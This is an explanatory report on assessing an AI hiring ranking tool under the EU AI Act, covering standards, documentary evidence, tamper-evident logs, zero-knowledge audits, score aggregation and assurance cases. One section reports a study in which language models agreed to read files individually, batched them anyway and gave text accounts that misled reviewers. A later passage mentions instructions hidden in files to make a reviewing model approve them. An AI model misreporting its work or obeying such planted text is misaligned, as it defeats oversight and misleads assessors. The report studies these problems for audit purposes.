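Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) wrote *capAI* to help providers prepare for the AI Act. A provider fills in an internal review protocol covering the system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The provider then prepares a summary datasheet for the EU's public database and, if it wishes, a scorecard for customers. The protocol stays confidential, so a rejected applicant would see only the provider's summary. The procedure is based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, and users have to update it to match the final law.

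IEEE 7000, published in 2021, covers an earlier stage. The design team explores how people will use the system, asks those affected which values matter to them, ranks the values and converts them into requirements. If past applicants said that a career break should not count against them, the provider would have to record how it handled that value. An auditor can trace the value from the workshop to the code. The team may still rank the value low, and following the standard does not establish that the finished tool is fair.

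### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

Providers hoped that this certificate would also satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because the standard's aims and definition of risk differ from the Act's. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A hiring system that penalises career breaks might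 seriously harm applicants but pose little risk to the provider's objectives, because few applicants sue.

European standards bodies wrote EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act and describes as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has clauses on responsibilities, staff competence, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It also describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights, but in an informative annex, so a provider can meet the standard without following it.

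In *EN 18286*, a webinar for the certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain that ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is about whether each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life. EN 18286 also covers reporting serious incidents to authorities, which they do not find in ISO/IEC 42001. They consider the two standards very similar on leadership, planning and support, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to start again.

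A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet Article 17. The presumption does not extend to Articles 9 to 15, which include the requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy and which other standards are meant to cover. "Quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the Act. The Act sets no limit on the gap between women's and men's results, so a good quality system does not set one either.

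The table gives the most that the employer could conclude if the ranking tool's provider used each instrument properly.

| Instrument | Who normally checks | What the employer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues' framework | The provider's own auditors | Someone with full access looked for harm before launch |
| capAI | The provider | The provider reviewed each stage of the tool's life |
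| IEEE 7000 | The provider, or an assessor it hires | The design team considered the values of the people affected |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier, which should follow ISO/IEC 42006 | The provider manages its AI work systematically |
| EN 18286 | The provider, or an outside assessor | The provider has the quality system that Article 17 requires |

### Who writes the standards

Private bodies draft the European standards, largely out of public view. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the European Commission's part in the process. The group wanted to know whom the experts on the drafting committee worked for, and to see the committee's minutes. The Commission had already told the group that data protection and copyright prevented wide publication, and that anyone could apply to take part through a national standards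 body.

The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it did not know who employed the experts. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

The Commission also defended the process, noting that drafting needs technical experts, many of whom work in industry. In a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, the Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. These are real safeguards, but the questionnaire results are on the same closed platform, so outsiders cannot check the figures. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC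 asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This probably favours organisations that can pay someone to attend regularly.

In 2026, the team of the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, met Commission officials to explore whether the Commission could legally require more openness. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

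The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them, because they then form part of EU law. Anyone should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286, but not the minutes that would explain its wording. An assessor may never learn why consultation with affected people was put in an informative annex.

### The AI Act's two routes

Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Under internal control, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The ranking tool's provider would check its quality system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark.

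Under the other route, a notified body assesses the quality system and the technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. If it still cannot reach a conclusion, it can ask for access to the model. After approval, the body audits the quality system periodically, and the provider must tell it about planned changes.

Among the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body, and a biometrics provider that has fully applied the relevant standards may choose internal control instead. The Commission has cited only EN 18286 so far, so no biometrics provider can make that choice yet. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Regulated products such as medical devices follow their own product law, which often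 requires a notified body.

Companies do not always get accurate advice about whether they need a third-party assessment. Naderi and colleagues include a slide advertising BSI's testing service, which states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need one. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, correctly says that self-assessment is available for most high-risk systems. The slide's error may be innocent, but BSI sells such assessments, and a customer who believed the slide could pay for one that the law does not require.

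The case for letting most providers assess themselves is that EU product law has long done so for many goods, outside assessors with AI expertise are scarce, and authorities can still inspect a system later. Self-assessment is harder to defend in hiring, where rejected applicants seldom know enough to alert an authority. An employer could go beyond the legal requirements with a contract that requires the provider to admit an auditor chosen by the employer and gives the head of recruitment the right to suspend the tool before it ranks applicants for another vacancy.

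## Checking the documents and records

The auditor dated the May suspension from the ranking tool's log rather than from the head of recruitment's memory, because the tool recorded the suspension when it took effect and she was describing it months later.

A record made as events happened is usually better evidence than an account written afterwards, because its author did not yet know what an assessor would hope to find. Later accounts are still useful when the record leaves out the reasons for a decision. For example, if a log shows that an engineer changed the cut-off on a certain day, the assessor would need to ask the engineer why.

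A document written long after an event can also look like a record made at the time. Suppose the provider hands over sixty signed review forms covering two years, and the file metadata show that they were all created on one afternoon shortly before the audit. The reviews may have taken place, but the forms are only someone's later recollection of them. Late paperwork is probably common. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that developers often work on several projects at once and regard documenting their data as time-consuming and unnecessary.

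### What each document can support

| Document | Who produces it, and when | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider, before sale, with updates | What the provider designed and tested | Whether the employer uses the tool that way |
| Automatic logs | The software, during use | What the tool did, and when | Why people acted as they did |
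| Instructions for use | The provider, with the tool | What the provider told the employer | Whether anyone read them |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployer, before first use | Which harms the deployer foresaw | Whether the safeguards worked |
| Model card | The model's developer, usually at release | The model's stated purpose, results and limits | How a product built on the model behaves |
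| Datasheet | Whoever compiled the dataset | Where the data came from and who labelled it | What the model learned from it |

*Article 11*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the contents, including the system's version, what the provider designed it to optimise for, the origin of the training data and the system's accuracy for particular groups. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, so an assessor knows whom to question and has a date to compare with the logs.

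Smaller providers may use a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. The ranking tool's provider could well qualify.

Annex IV requires the provider to describe how it helps deployers interpret the output, but does not mention appeals. The provider could therefore submit a complete file without showing whether a rejected applicant can contest the result.

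Logs may not help much either. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a result, so the ranking tool's provider can decide whether to record which recruiter opened an application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient, because many failures come from unclear roles and from how people delegate and oversee. That seems right for appeals, since an entry reading "appeal closed" does not show that anyone reconsidered the application. More detailed logs would also mean closer monitoring of recruiters, and a works council may object.

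The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An inspector or a court may ask about a rejection after that, when an employer that keeps only the minimum may have deleted the best evidence. The contract can set a longer period, within the limits of data protection law.

Instructions for use matter most when the provider and the employer blame each other. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and to cover known circumstances that affect accuracy. If the instructions warn against ranking scanned CVs and the employer ranks them anyway, the provider has a good defence.

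The fundamental rights impact assessment is the only one of these documents that the Act expressly requires to describe complaint mechanisms. The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires it to cover who is likely to be affected, what could harm them and how people will oversee the system. A city council using the ranking tool would have to write one and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but an ordinary private employer would not. The deployer writes the assessment before first use, so an assessor can compare it with what happened later but cannot use it as evidence that the complaints procedure works.

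Researchers proposed model cards and datasheets as voluntary formats, but Annex IV now requires datasheets on training data where relevant. If the ranking tool runs on another company's language model, that company's model card describes that model, not how the tool treats accountants.

### Five checks on one claim

The assessor next checks the claim that rejected applicants can learn why they were unsuccessful and contest the result. The European Commission's *Article 86* supports the first half. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but it does not mention contesting the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.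 EU data protection law includes a right to contest, but only for decisions based entirely on automated processing, and the employer would reply that a recruiter made the decision.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies to hiring tools yet. The Future of Privacy Forum does not list the article's chapter among the postponed provisions, but Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The assessor can still test the claim, because it concerns what the employer does.

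The employer says that thirty applicants asked for an explanation this year and hands over thirty files. It also provides an annual report, in which it says that every applicant received specific reasons and that a reviewer considered all twelve appeals.

The assessor first checks whether any records are missing, because contradictions in a missing file would go unnoticed. Before opening the folder, the assessor lists the records that should exist. The ticketing system numbers requests consecutively, and these run from 101 to 134, but the folder contains only 30 of the 34. The employer finds three of the missing four, and the assessor counts the last as a request without a reply.

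Next, the assessor looks for contradictions inside the file. The report's text gives the number of appeals as twelve, but the table in its annex adds up to eleven, which could be a typing error. A review dated 6 June is harder to explain, because the staff list in the same folder shows that the reviewer joined the company on 1 July.

To check traceability, the assessor follows one sentence of the report back to the raw data. From "Every applicant received specific reasons", the assessor goes to the letter for request 117, which cites "insufficient recent experience". The letter is based on an explanation that the tool stored with the score, which gives a two-year career break as the main reason. The letter is not exactly false, but it does not mention the career break, so the applicant does not know about that deduction and cannot contest it.

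The assessor also checks the twelve appeals against the hiring records. In nine cases, another applicant had accepted the job before the review began. Under the assessor's original plan, this refutes the claim, because even a careful review is not an appeal if it cannot change the result.

To corroborate the employer's copies, the assessor needs records that someone else made or kept, because a second report based on the same folder would repeat any mistake in it. Ten applicants agree to forward the letters they received. Eight letters match the employer's copies. The other two applicants received only a standard rejection, and the employer's copies of their letters are drafts that nobody sent.

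Official records can disagree too. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) found a breast cancer detection product listed in risk class IIa in the EU's database of medical devices, but in the higher class IIb on a Dutch university hospital's list. The database entry referred to the older law on medical devices, which may explain the difference, but a reader would have to compare the two records to notice it.

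Finally, the assessor checks that the documents describe the version in use. The provider's file covers version 3.2, but the log shows that the employer switched to version 3.3 on 1 September. Nine of the requests came from applicants whom the new version had ranked, and nobody had tested its explanations. An obvious mismatch on the cover page would justify doing this check first. Otherwise it is better to wait until the earlier checks have shown that the log is reliable.

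### How good the documents usually are

Fehr and colleagues measured how much vendors of medical AI tell the public. In January 2023, they collected public documents on 14 radiology products with the CE mark, all in class IIb, which covers medium- to high-risk devices. One researcher scored each product on 55 questions, giving a full point for full disclosure and half a point for partial disclosure.

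The median product scored 29.1%, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. All 14 products had some public information about their inputs and outputs, but half had none about their training data. Only five had a published comparison of results across demographic groups, and no vendor described how it monitored for bias. The average score on the ethics questions was 16.6%.

These figures measure disclosure, so a vendor would earn the same point for a false statement as for a true one. The researcher spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, and Fehr and colleagues could not tell whether the information described the latest version of the software. Regulators may have seen much more than the public, but a patient has only the public documents, just as a rejected applicant would.

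American documents have similar gaps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it authorises, and researchers scored 1,012 summaries for AI devices on 17 characteristics. The average score was 3.3. After the agency and its partners issued principles of good practice in 2021, the average rose by only 0.88 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.23.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. It found that 15.5% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and healthy people whom a device classifies correctly. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023,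 found demographic information of any kind in only 4.5% of summaries. Reporting has therefore probably improved, although from a very low level.

Liang and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. An ethics assessor most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, and so can conclude little from the existence of a model card alone.

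### When an AI system reports on its own work

Some of the records an assessor reads are now AI systems' own accounts of their work. Suppose the employer has an AI assistant prepare the appeals and tells it to read each application individually, and the assistant reports that it did.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested how far such statements can be trusted. Six language models were given 50 files and told to open each one separately. Under the default wording, no model complied in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction all ten times, then processed the files in a batch anyway. The evidence came from the tool-call log, where the surrounding software records each file a model opens and each program it runs.

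Nine people then read only the models' text and judged which sessions had followed the instruction. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Language models acting as judges were right about 60% of the time at best, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scoring from the tool-call log was at least 95% accurate.

Models complied in 97% of sessions when told to record a reason for each decision, but in 4% when told to find and mask personal data before analysing a file. They were thus most reliable at producing the kind of text that an assessor of documents would read.

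Shin argues that no reader, human or machine, can reliably detect the problem from text alone. The mathematical proof supports only the narrower claim that a reader cannot recover behaviour that left no trace in the text. The better judges were more accurate than guessing, so some behaviour probably does leave traces. The failure was also easier to correct than the main result suggests. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to between 90% and 100% in four of the six models, and a single correction worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Companies now use newer models, which may behave differently.

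The employer would still need the log to find out whether a ban or a correction had worked. The assistant should not be able to edit that log. Even then, an entry shows that the assistant opened an application, but not that it considered the contents.

### Records that reveal tampering

A log is weaker evidence if the company can change it later. One remedy uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

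*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes an "evidence bundle" in which each document gets a fingerprint and a time stamp. People can add documents but not replace them. Another fingerprint covers the whole bundle. Anyone who later receives the documents can recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the original ones.

The employer could send a fingerprint of each day's appeals log to the works council every evening. If someone later changed a case's closing date from 20 March to 8 March, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. The works council would not have to see any applicant's data. Someone outside the company needs to hold the fingerprints, because otherwise the employer could replace the log and its fingerprint together.

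Saparning would also refuse authorisation if any required type of evidence were missing, and argues that this design prevents paper compliance. The design cannot fully prevent it, because an invented review form still has a valid fingerprint, and the time stamp shows only that the form existed by a certain date. The bundle would have revealed that the sixty forms were created in one afternoon, but it would not have exposed false forms created on the right days.

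### Proving a result without revealing the model

Providers often refuse to show an assessor their model because it is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for using such proofs in AI audits.

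For the ranking tool, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of version 3.2, which commits it to that model without disclosing it. An applicant then asks why she scored 64. The provider has to prove a statement of the form:

C(x, w) = y

The input x is what the assessor can see, which is her application and the published fingerprint, and w is the secret numbers that make up the model. C is a calculation that checks that w matches the fingerprint and then computes the score, y. Software rewrites this calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit that form. It then produces a short proof that the assessor's computer can check. If a different model had produced the score of 64, the provider would have no practical way to make a valid proof.

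This is a strong form of the version check. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently under test than on the road. A provider could likewise show the assessor a careful model and sell a cruder one, but it could not prove that the careful model had produced the rejections made in actual use.

The same method can support claims about groups. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an earlier system that works with more than 1,000 participants and verifies demographic parity and equalised odds without revealing the model or its data. The assessor still has to decide whether those are the right measures and whether the data represent real applicants. Proof that version 3.2 gave an applicant a score of 64 does not establish that she deserved that score or that anyone read her appeal.

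Proofs take a lot of computing, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge auditing mainly for audits on demand. Proving only a random sample of results takes less. Suppose the provider commits to all 6,000 scores, and the assessor then randomly selects 5% of them for proof. If 60 scores came from another model, the chance of selecting at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only five did, the chance is about 23%. Sampling is therefore useful for catching a provider that regularly substitutes another model, but it will probably miss interference with a few applications.

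### Language models that read compliance files

A technical file can run to thousands of pages, and providers and assessors would like language models to read it for them. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well models judge compliance from such documentation. A language model wrote 120 excerpts from technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and legal experts judged whether each system complied with particular articles of the AI Act. The benchmark compares other models' judgements with the experts'.

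Because the systems are fictional, the benchmark measures how well a model reads a file but cannot measure whether it would notice that the file is untrue. A model might correctly conclude that the employer's annual report describes a proper appeals procedure, but it could not discover that two of the letters were never sent unless it also had the applicants' copies of the correspondence.

An assessor should also look at each kind of error separately. Suppose a file contains 200 statements, 20 of which lack support, and the model catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 27 statements, 18 of them correctly, and misses two. Checking 27 statements by hand is much quicker than checking 200. But an assessor who samples 30 of the 173 statements the model passed has only about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of the two it missed.

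The assessor can estimate these rates by planting errors in old files, such as a test report with no signature or an accuracy figure that differs between two chapters. Some errors should be detectable only by comparing documents, because a model may be good at detecting a missing section but poor at detecting a reviewer's signature that predates their employment. A provider might also hide instructions in a file for the model to approve it, so the assessor should convert the documents to plain text and search for such instructions. After each run, the assessor can check the tool-call log to confirm that the model opened every document its output lists as read.

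## Combining the evidence into a decision

The assessor now has fairness statistics, notes from observed sessions, an audit report and a folder of rejection letters about one tool. The employer wants to know whether to approve, restrict or refuse it. The assessor can reach a decision by scoring each result and combining the scores, or by writing an argument that connects the results to a conclusion and records the doubts. Scores are useful for comparing products, but an argument is a better basis for deciding whether a system may be used on people.

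### Combining scores

Mattioli and colleagues developed their scoring method in Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical systems. The assessor first arranges the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and the most specific attributes at the leaves. The assessor then evaluates each leaf with a metric or some other method, converts every result to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combines the scores into one.

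The conversion already involves judgement. One person might score a five-point gap between women and men at 0.9 and another at 0.5. To keep the steps on each scale equal, Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, a method in which people judge how much better one result is than another.

Suppose the employer is considering a rival tool that scores 0.4 on fairness, 0.8 on oversight, 0.9 on contestability and 0.9 on accountability. Its average score is 0.75, which is above a pass mark of 0.7, but the tool fails if the employer goes by its lowest score.

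The average lets a good complaints procedure make up for an unfair ranking, even though the procedure does little for the women whom the ranking pushed down. But the weakest-score rule gives this tool the same result as one that scores 0.4 on everything, so it can't help compare the two.

A separate minimum for each criterion avoids both problems. OECD's *MISSION KI* describes a voluntary German standard from November 2025 that works this way. The organisation first decides how much protection each criterion needs in the planned use. A high need requires an A on a scale from A to D, and top grades on other criteria cannot make up for a shortfall. The standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it does not fit the ranking tool, but an assessor could still apply its rule there. The standard's weakness is that organisations can assess themselves. Before any testing, a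 provider could lower the grade it must reach by rating the need for non-discrimination as moderate.

### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. Depending on those weights, the result can fall anywhere from the lowest score to the highest.

The rival tool scores 0.9 for the explanations it gives rejected applicants and 0.4 for the appeals it offers them. Applicants need both, because an explanation alone can't change the decision and an appeal is hard to argue without one. The assessor therefore gives each criterion a weight of only 0.3 alone, but gives the two together a weight of 1. Sebag (2022) calls this synergy in *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals*, meaning that the combination is worth at least as much as the sum of its parts.

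Both criteria reach 0.4, so that much counts at the full weight of 1. Only the explanations go on from 0.4 to 0.9, so the remaining 0.5 counts at a weight of 0.3:

0.4 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.55

The ordinary mean is 0.65. With more criteria, the assessor sorts the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies each increase by the weight of the set of criteria whose scores reach the higher level. The next table shows how the weights affect the result for the same two scores.

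| Weight of each criterion alone | Result | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | The weakest score |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | The mean |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | The best score |

A weight above 0.5 means that the criteria partly duplicate each other, so doing well on one is nearly enough.

*The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) proves that this is the only possible formula if people's preferences meet certain conditions. The proof does not supply the formula's weights, and there are 14 of them for four criteria and 1,022 for ten. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) describes a common simplification that ignores interactions among three or more criteria, which reduces the number for ten criteria to 54, still more than a panel of past applicants could sensibly discuss. A rejected applicant can understand a rule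 that explanations and appeals must each score at least 0.7, but would struggle to dispute a weight of 0.3.

The French programme has also tried other formulas. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) uses tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers.

### Who sets the weights

In the simple average, fairness counts for 25%. If it counts for more than about 36%, and the other three attributes share the rest equally, the rival tool's score falls below 0.7 and the tool fails. Choosing the weight means deciding how much unfairness to women a good complaints procedure can offset, which is an ethical decision even when an engineer makes it.

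In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) list the usual sources of weights, including expert judgement, pairwise comparisons of criteria, and calculations from the data. Their own method calculates weights automatically, because military simulations produce too many situations for a person to weigh each one. They reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties contribute less to the decision and should get less weight.

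This makes some sense for choosing between options, since a factor that is the same for all of them doesn't help distinguish them. But it would be a perverse rule for approving systems, because if every hiring tool on the market disadvantaged women equally, fairness would count for almost nothing. Akay and colleagues accept that their weights differ from what a person considers important. They assume that the commander has already approved the ethical measures, and they leave the final choice to the commander.

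The people who helped choose the criteria for the ranking tool, including past applicants, should also set any weights before they see the results. The report can then include how much the weights would have to change to reverse the decision.

### An assurance case for the ranking tool

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level claim to narrower claims and their evidence. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Britain's offshore industry formally adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. Assurance cases now often inform the approval of systems in aviation, defence and healthcare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims, evidence and arguments, where an argument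 is the rule for inferring a claim from the evidence.

The top-level claim is that it is ethically acceptable for the employer to use the ranking tool for junior accounting vacancies. The argument is that this holds only if all four of the assessor's claims hold, because none can make up for the failure of another. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence in favour | Main doubt | Outcome |
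|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking does not unjustifiably disadvantage women | Over twenty vacancies, 44% of qualified women and 45% of qualified men reached the top fifty | With chance variation, the true gap could be as large as 5.8 points, and the employer has since switched to version 3.3 | Undecided |
| Recruiters can overrule the ranking, and they do | With observers present, recruiters moved up 34 of 40 planted applications | In ordinary weeks, they moved up 14 of 40 | Refuted |
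| Rejected applicants can learn why and contest the result | Eight of ten letters that applicants forwarded matched the employer's copies | In nine of twelve appeals, someone else had already accepted the job | Refuted |
| A named person answers for errors | After the repairs, 20 of 20 sampled complaints reached the head of recruitment on time, and she suspended the tool herself | Up to 14% of complaints could still go wrong | Supported, with a doubt accepted |

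Safety engineers call a recorded doubt of this kind a defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team has to gather evidence on each one. The team can drop a doubt if the evidence refutes it, but has to change the system or the argument if the evidence sustains it. The team may also accept a doubt as a residual risk. The top-level claim has no support until the team has dealt with every doubt in one of these ways.

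*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumption behind it, its severity and, if the team dismisses it, why. One doubt about the ranking tool is that the panel deciding who is qualified may share the tool's bias against career breaks. The severity is high because the fairness result depends on that panel. The assessor asks a second panel, with different instructions about career breaks, to judge 200 women's applications. It finds 52 qualified, where the first panel found 50, so the assessor dismisses the doubt and records both numbers. A reader can then object if they think 200 applications are too few.

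### Ethical acceptability as the top claim

Porter and colleagues offer a reusable template, called PRAISE, for cases like this. They define a system's use as ethically acceptable if the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Somebody will object to almost any system, so the test is whether the objection is reasonable.

The template is based on four principles from medical ethics, supported by transparency. The team lists the benefits for each affected group, then the remaining risks, then the constraints on people's autonomy. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why benefits need evidence too: "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

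The team considers justice last but gives it priority. It compares the three lists and looks for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit, or one that gets minimal benefit and no compensation. If the team cannot remove such a combination by changing the system or its use, the working assumption is that the system should not be deployed. The team then checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities.

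For the ranking tool, this would identify accountants who have taken career breaks. An average over all applicants would show a benefit, because recruiters save time and many applicants get a quicker answer, but for most of these accountants that answer is a rejection.

In the final step, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical limits until everyone can endorse the distribution. Porter and colleagues favoured holding participants to a shared aim and having an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on it. They thought this more workable than asking participants to imagine not knowing their own place in society, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed.

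The template deals with who gains and who loses better than anything in a scoring formula, but it is untested. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary robot taxi service, and they say it is still an open question how to measure several of its elements, including psychological harm and constraints on autonomy. They leave out responsibility, which they think needs a separate argument, so the template would not cover the claim about the head of recruitment. It is also unclear who decides whether an objection is unreasonable, and an employer will be tempted to judge most complaints from rejected applicants that way.

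*Ethical Assurance* (2022), by Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, sets out a less fixed method. It extends safety cases to wider ethical, social and legal goals and relies on affected people taking part in the deliberation. The institute also offers free software for building and sharing such cases. Starting from the people affected makes the case more likely to cover what matters to them, while starting from a ready-made template makes it harder for a provider to leave out an awkward principle. Porter and colleagues try to do both by fixing the template and having affected people help to fill it in and, if necessary, revise it.

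### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is acceptable tend to find that it is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The fleet had a safety case, but the official review found that the people responsible for it had widely assumed Nimrods were safe anyway.

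The main remedy is to look for doubts deliberately. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a method that includes counter-cases in this search. Authors can also write a separate argument for having confidence in the main one. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes common logical errors that reviewers can check for. A provider argues in a circle if it claims that its tool is fair because its fairness team approved it, and that the team is reliable because it approves only fair tools.

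These remedies can fail in the same way as the case itself. An author who wants the system to pass can list weak doubts and refute them all. *Defeater Cards* warns against such "confidence-inflating" entries and warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to look rigorous. Practitioners have used defeaters on real systems to counter their own bias, but this does not show that the systems became safer.

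Who looks for the doubts matters more than what form they take. The employer could pay a second assessor a fixed fee to write the best case for refusing the tool, and let the panel of past applicants add to it. A biased assessor can also skew a scoring system by choosing its scales and weights, but in an assurance case a critic can at least find the step that went wrong.

### When the evidence conflicts

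The recruiters passed the planted-error test when they were observed, moving up 85% of the applications, but failed it in ordinary weeks, when they moved up 35%. The assessor should rely on the result from ordinary weeks, because the claim is about what recruiters do on a working day. Pooling the two tests would hide the failure, since the combined result is 48 of 80 applications, or 60%, which is above the 50% that the plan requires. The difference between the two results is far too large to blame on chance, but the assessor should still check that the two sets of applications were equally strong. The observed result also shows that the recruiters can catch the errors, so the remedy probably lies in their workload or incentives.

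In general, the evidence that bears most directly on the claim should outweigh evidence that is only more precise, such as an override rate from the log.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes building confidence in a system by combining consistent evidence from diverse methods, such as testing and formal proof. This works to the extent that the methods would fail for different reasons, which two reports based on the same folder would not.

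Sometimes results appear to conflict only because they measure different things. The employer's fairness figures show that the ranking treats women and men almost equally, but they cover only that comparison, in one type of job, for version 3.2. Recruiters still need to catch errors that nobody tested for, such as a misread foreign diploma or a fault in version 3.3, so it matters that they seldom correct the ranking. Good metrics therefore cannot compensate for poor oversight. The European experiment with biased recommendations showed that oversight cannot compensate for poor metrics either.

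Some uncertainty will remain, and either the applicants or the provider and employer must bear it. An applicant cannot get a lost vacancy back, which is a reason to make the provider and employer show that the tool is acceptable rather than make applicants show that it is not. The employer can fairly answer that refusing the tool also does harm, because recruiters working alone make biased decisions too, but it needs figures to support this. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified, so "no worse than before" may be a low standard.

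On this evidence, the assessor should refuse approval for the way the employer uses the tool now. A restricted use might be acceptable if each restriction deals with a claim that failed:

- Recruiters read every application before they see the ranking, which then serves as a second opinion.
- The employer fills no post until the period for appeals has ended.
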